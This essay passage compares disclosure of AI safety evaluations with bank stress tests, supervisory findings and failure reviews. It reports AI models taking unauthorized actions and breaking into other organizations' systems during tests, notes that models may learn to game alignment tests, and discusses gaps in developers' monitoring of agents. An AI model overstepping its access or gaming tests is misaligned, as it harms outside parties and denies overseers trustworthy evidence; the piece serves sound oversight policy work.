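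Publication dates should be fixed in advance. If evaluators publish only when they are worried, readers will take any publication as a warning, and if developers choose the dates, they can wait for a good result. Charnock and colleagues expect a similar problem with one-off assessments, which developers may be more willing to commission when they think the findings will be favorable.

Europe's experience with bank stress tests suggests publishing the numbers rather than a pass or a fail. Allied Irish Banks passed its stress test in July 2010 and needed another rescue two months later. Anthropic's statement that its research had not sped up "by a factor of 2" had a similar flaw, because it left out that the company's own estimate was just below 2.

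Publishing a single number can also mislead readers. According to Brinsa, METR's main analysis found that Anthropic's scores on a combined set of benchmarks had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Changing one assumption about task difficulty produced estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. A reader who sees only 1.9 will think it more certain than METR does. Ireland's central bank addressed this problem in 2011 by publishing its loss estimates for each type of loan, so that skeptics could substitute their own. AI evaluators could publish their assumptions and the results under several alternatives.

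The comparison with stress tests is weakest for tests of a model's goals. Bank supervisors agree on what a capital ratio is, and researchers can later compare projected losses with real ones. Cotra points out that when a model does well on an alignment test, it is hard to tell whether training has just taught it to game the test. Scores on well-defined tasks, such as finding security flaws, therefore deserve more prominence than scores meant to show whether a model is trustworthy.

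Evaluators can publish scores without publishing the questions, which developers could use to game the test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria for this reason. Evaluators could release the questions when they retire the test, so that other researchers could look for mistakes.

Audit results also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues warn that a change to a model or its software can make a conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so each result should identify the version tested and expire when important conditions change. Stress tests are simpler in this respect because they start from a bank's balance sheet on a known date.

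Some scores measure how well a model could help with an attack. Criminals might use a high score to choose a model, but governments and the developer's customers can also use it to see where safeguards matter most. Evaluators could publish the overall score and withhold the tasks and the model's answers.

### Weaknesses not yet fixed

When an evaluator finds a gap in a developer's systems for monitoring its AI agents, the closest banking equivalent is a matter requiring attention (MRA), which examiners send privately to the bank. Secrecy gives the bank time to fix the problem, but without an enforced deadline the bank may not do so. Some of the examiners' findings about Silicon Valley Bank had been open for more than two years when it failed.

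Those old findings also show the danger of publishing automatically, because they concerned technology, data or vendors and could have interested hackers. The European Central Bank avoided this risk in its 2024 cyberattack test by publishing only general results.

AI developers can often fix problems faster than banks can. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic fixed one flaw less than 24 hours after METR identified it. The deadline for fixing a flaw could therefore be a few months. Suppose an evaluator reports three flaws on March 1 and allows 90 days. The developer fixes two by March 10, and the evaluator describes them in its next quarterly report. The third is still open on May 30, so the evaluator publishes its general nature, seriousness and age, but nothing that would help an attacker. Outsiders can then press the developer to fix it.

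Charnock and colleagues propose something similar, with quarterly reports that would list recommendations the developer had not yet addressed. As with bank findings, the confidentiality period should start when the evaluator reports the flaw, so that a developer cannot extend it by delaying repairs.

Secrecy is justified only for weaknesses that somebody could exploit. Jurkovic and colleagues concluded that Anthropic's evidence could not confidently rule out misalignment. Knowing about this gap in knowledge gives an attacker almost nothing, but it helps governments and customers judge how much to trust the company's assurances. Evaluators should publish such criticism immediately.

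AI audit findings differ from MRAs in who might misuse them. Bank supervisors worry about depositors, but an AI evaluator has to consider attackers, and perhaps the agents themselves, which might find a published description of a monitoring gap. Several developers may also share a weakness, so the evaluator may need to warn the others privately before publishing, even if the first developer has finished its repairs.

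Anonymous totals are less useful in AI than in banking. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered four companies. A count of serious flaws across four companies would invite guesses about which one had most of them, and each company could subtract its own to get the total for the other three. Totals protect a company better when they cover dozens of companies or several years.

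### Overall ratings

A single grade for a developer's safety would resemble a CAMELS rating, which US bank regulators keep confidential mainly because publishing it could cause bank runs. That reason barely applies to AI. The stronger objection to publishing a safety grade is that it may be wrong or out of date.

Silicon Valley Bank is the clearest warning that a good rating can miss serious problems, because its liquidity was still rated satisfactory when the bank run began. Its examiners were slow to reverse a recent good rating, and an AI evaluator might be just as reluctant to reverse a published grade.

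AI safety grades would start with less evidence of their accuracy than CAMELS ratings have. Bank examiners have rated thousands of institutions, and researchers can check how often poor ratings preceded failures. There are only a few leading AI developers, and none of their models has caused the kind of catastrophe that a safety grade is supposed to predict, so nobody can yet show that a developer graded 2 is safer than one graded 3.

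In its October review, METR judged the overall risk to be low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities. Each new model is likely to weaken that defense. If the models had been safe because of good safeguards, readers might have expected the next, more capable version to be safe too. Readers cannot learn the reason from the grade alone, so a published grade should come with its main reasons and the developments that would change it.

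Brundage and colleagues' assurance levels avoid part of this problem because they grade the audit instead of the developer. Each level indicates how far the auditors could verify the company's statements independently, which auditors can judge reasonably well. Companies might advertise a high assurance level as if it were a safety award. Auditors could reduce this risk by always printing the level beside their conclusions.

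Charnock and colleagues think standard ratings could be useful in summary reports when evaluators have used similar scopes and methods. The best ratings to start with would cover narrow practices, such as how quickly a developer reviews alerts about its agents. Evaluators could compare these ratings across companies and later check whether companies with better ratings had fewer incidents.

### Binding decisions

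The evidence for publishing is strongest for binding orders. After formal orders against banks became public in 1989, supervisors acted sooner and no general panic followed. AI developers have no deposits to lose, so the main harm from publishing such orders would be smaller than in banking.

Outside evaluators cannot make binding decisions, which would have to come from a government or from the developer's own executives and board. Wills's supervisors would have the necessary powers, and a law that created them could also require them to publish each decision and the reasons for it. The reasons matter because a vague warning, like the 2026 letter about American Express's resolution plan, is hard to answer.

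Some delay in publication may be necessary. US bank regulators can postpone publishing an order if publication would seriously threaten the bank's soundness. For AI, the equivalent would be an order that revealed an unfixed security flaw. The supervisor could announce the restriction at once and publish the technical reasons after the flaw is fixed.

While assessments remain voluntary, a developer's response to recommendations is the closest thing to a binding decision. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to report findings to a senior employee with formal responsibility for safety, take serious unresolved ones to the board and, in exceptional cases, send a largely unredacted report to a government body. If the board overruled the company's safety staff, publishing that fact would let customers, investors and legislators judge the decision. Companies already announce some decisions of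 this kind. Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic have reported slowing part of their training to improve safety. But developers choose which decisions to announce, and they are less likely to announce that they proceeded despite a warning.

Publication could also push officials toward informal pressure, such as privately asking for a model's release to be postponed. The banking evidence does not show how often this happens, because agencies keep informal actions secret. An AI regulator could avoid this gap by recording every informal request from the start and publishing the records after a fixed delay.

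The banking precedent is less helpful on how to announce a decision. An order against a bank usually lets it keep serving its customers, whereas an order to withdraw an AI model could immediately disable products that thousands of businesses have built on it. Those businesses would need notice and perhaps time to switch. Because there are so few developers, each order might be the first of its kind, and a regulator would have little standard wording to copy. That could make its early orders clearer than bank regulators' orders, which grew longer and harder to read after they became public.

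### Incident reviews

The original letters and ratings from Silicon Valley Bank's examiners let the public judge their decisions in a way that the FDIC's own accounts of other bank failures did not. This is a reason to publish the records of an AI incident along with the reviewer's conclusions.

Some AI reviews already contain useful evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers misbehavior that Britain's AI Security Institute reported on August 4. Anthropic published the assessment on October 23, alongside an independent report. In 9 of the institute's 43 test runs, the model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. The total is as important as the nine because it shows that the problem was not a freak event. Readers of Silicon Valley Bank's file could not make a similar comparison with banks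 that survived.

Expecting outside scrutiny can bring incidents to light. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. While assembling transcripts to share with METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). This is only one example, but bank supervisors also changed their behavior after 1989 because they expected the public to see their orders.

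A developer's account of its own incident is limited because the developer controls the investigation. Anthropic designed the search, used its own model to review the 9.2 million transcripts flagged in the first stage, and decided what counted as severe. Outside reviewers should be able to repeat part of such a search on a random sample, and they should disclose the limits of their own review. METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face incident does this well. As Charnock and colleagues note, it describes its methods, its restricted access and the significance of the redactions.

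Unlike a failed bank, an AI developer stays in business after an incident, so the same engineers may have to explain the next one. They could become guarded if a published review blames them by name. Charnock and colleagues also warn that documents shared with evaluators, including incident reports, may become easier for courts to demand. Reviewers could reduce these fears by leaving out junior employees' names while still showing what senior managers knew and decided.

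Speed matters more than in banking, because a prompt review can prevent the same problem at another developer. In all four of Anthropic's cases, the same outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. Other developers using similar tests would want to know this within days. A short factual notice could come first and the full review later.

A law that requires publication also has to define an incident, and a narrow definition can exclude important cases, as the rule on reviewing bank failures excluded Washington Mutual. According to Goyal and colleagues, the break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger the reporting requirement in California's AI law, SB 53, because the law covers incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk outside an evaluation. A requirement that applied whenever an AI agent entered another organization's systems without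 permission would have covered that break-in and the four cases that Anthropic chose to disclose.
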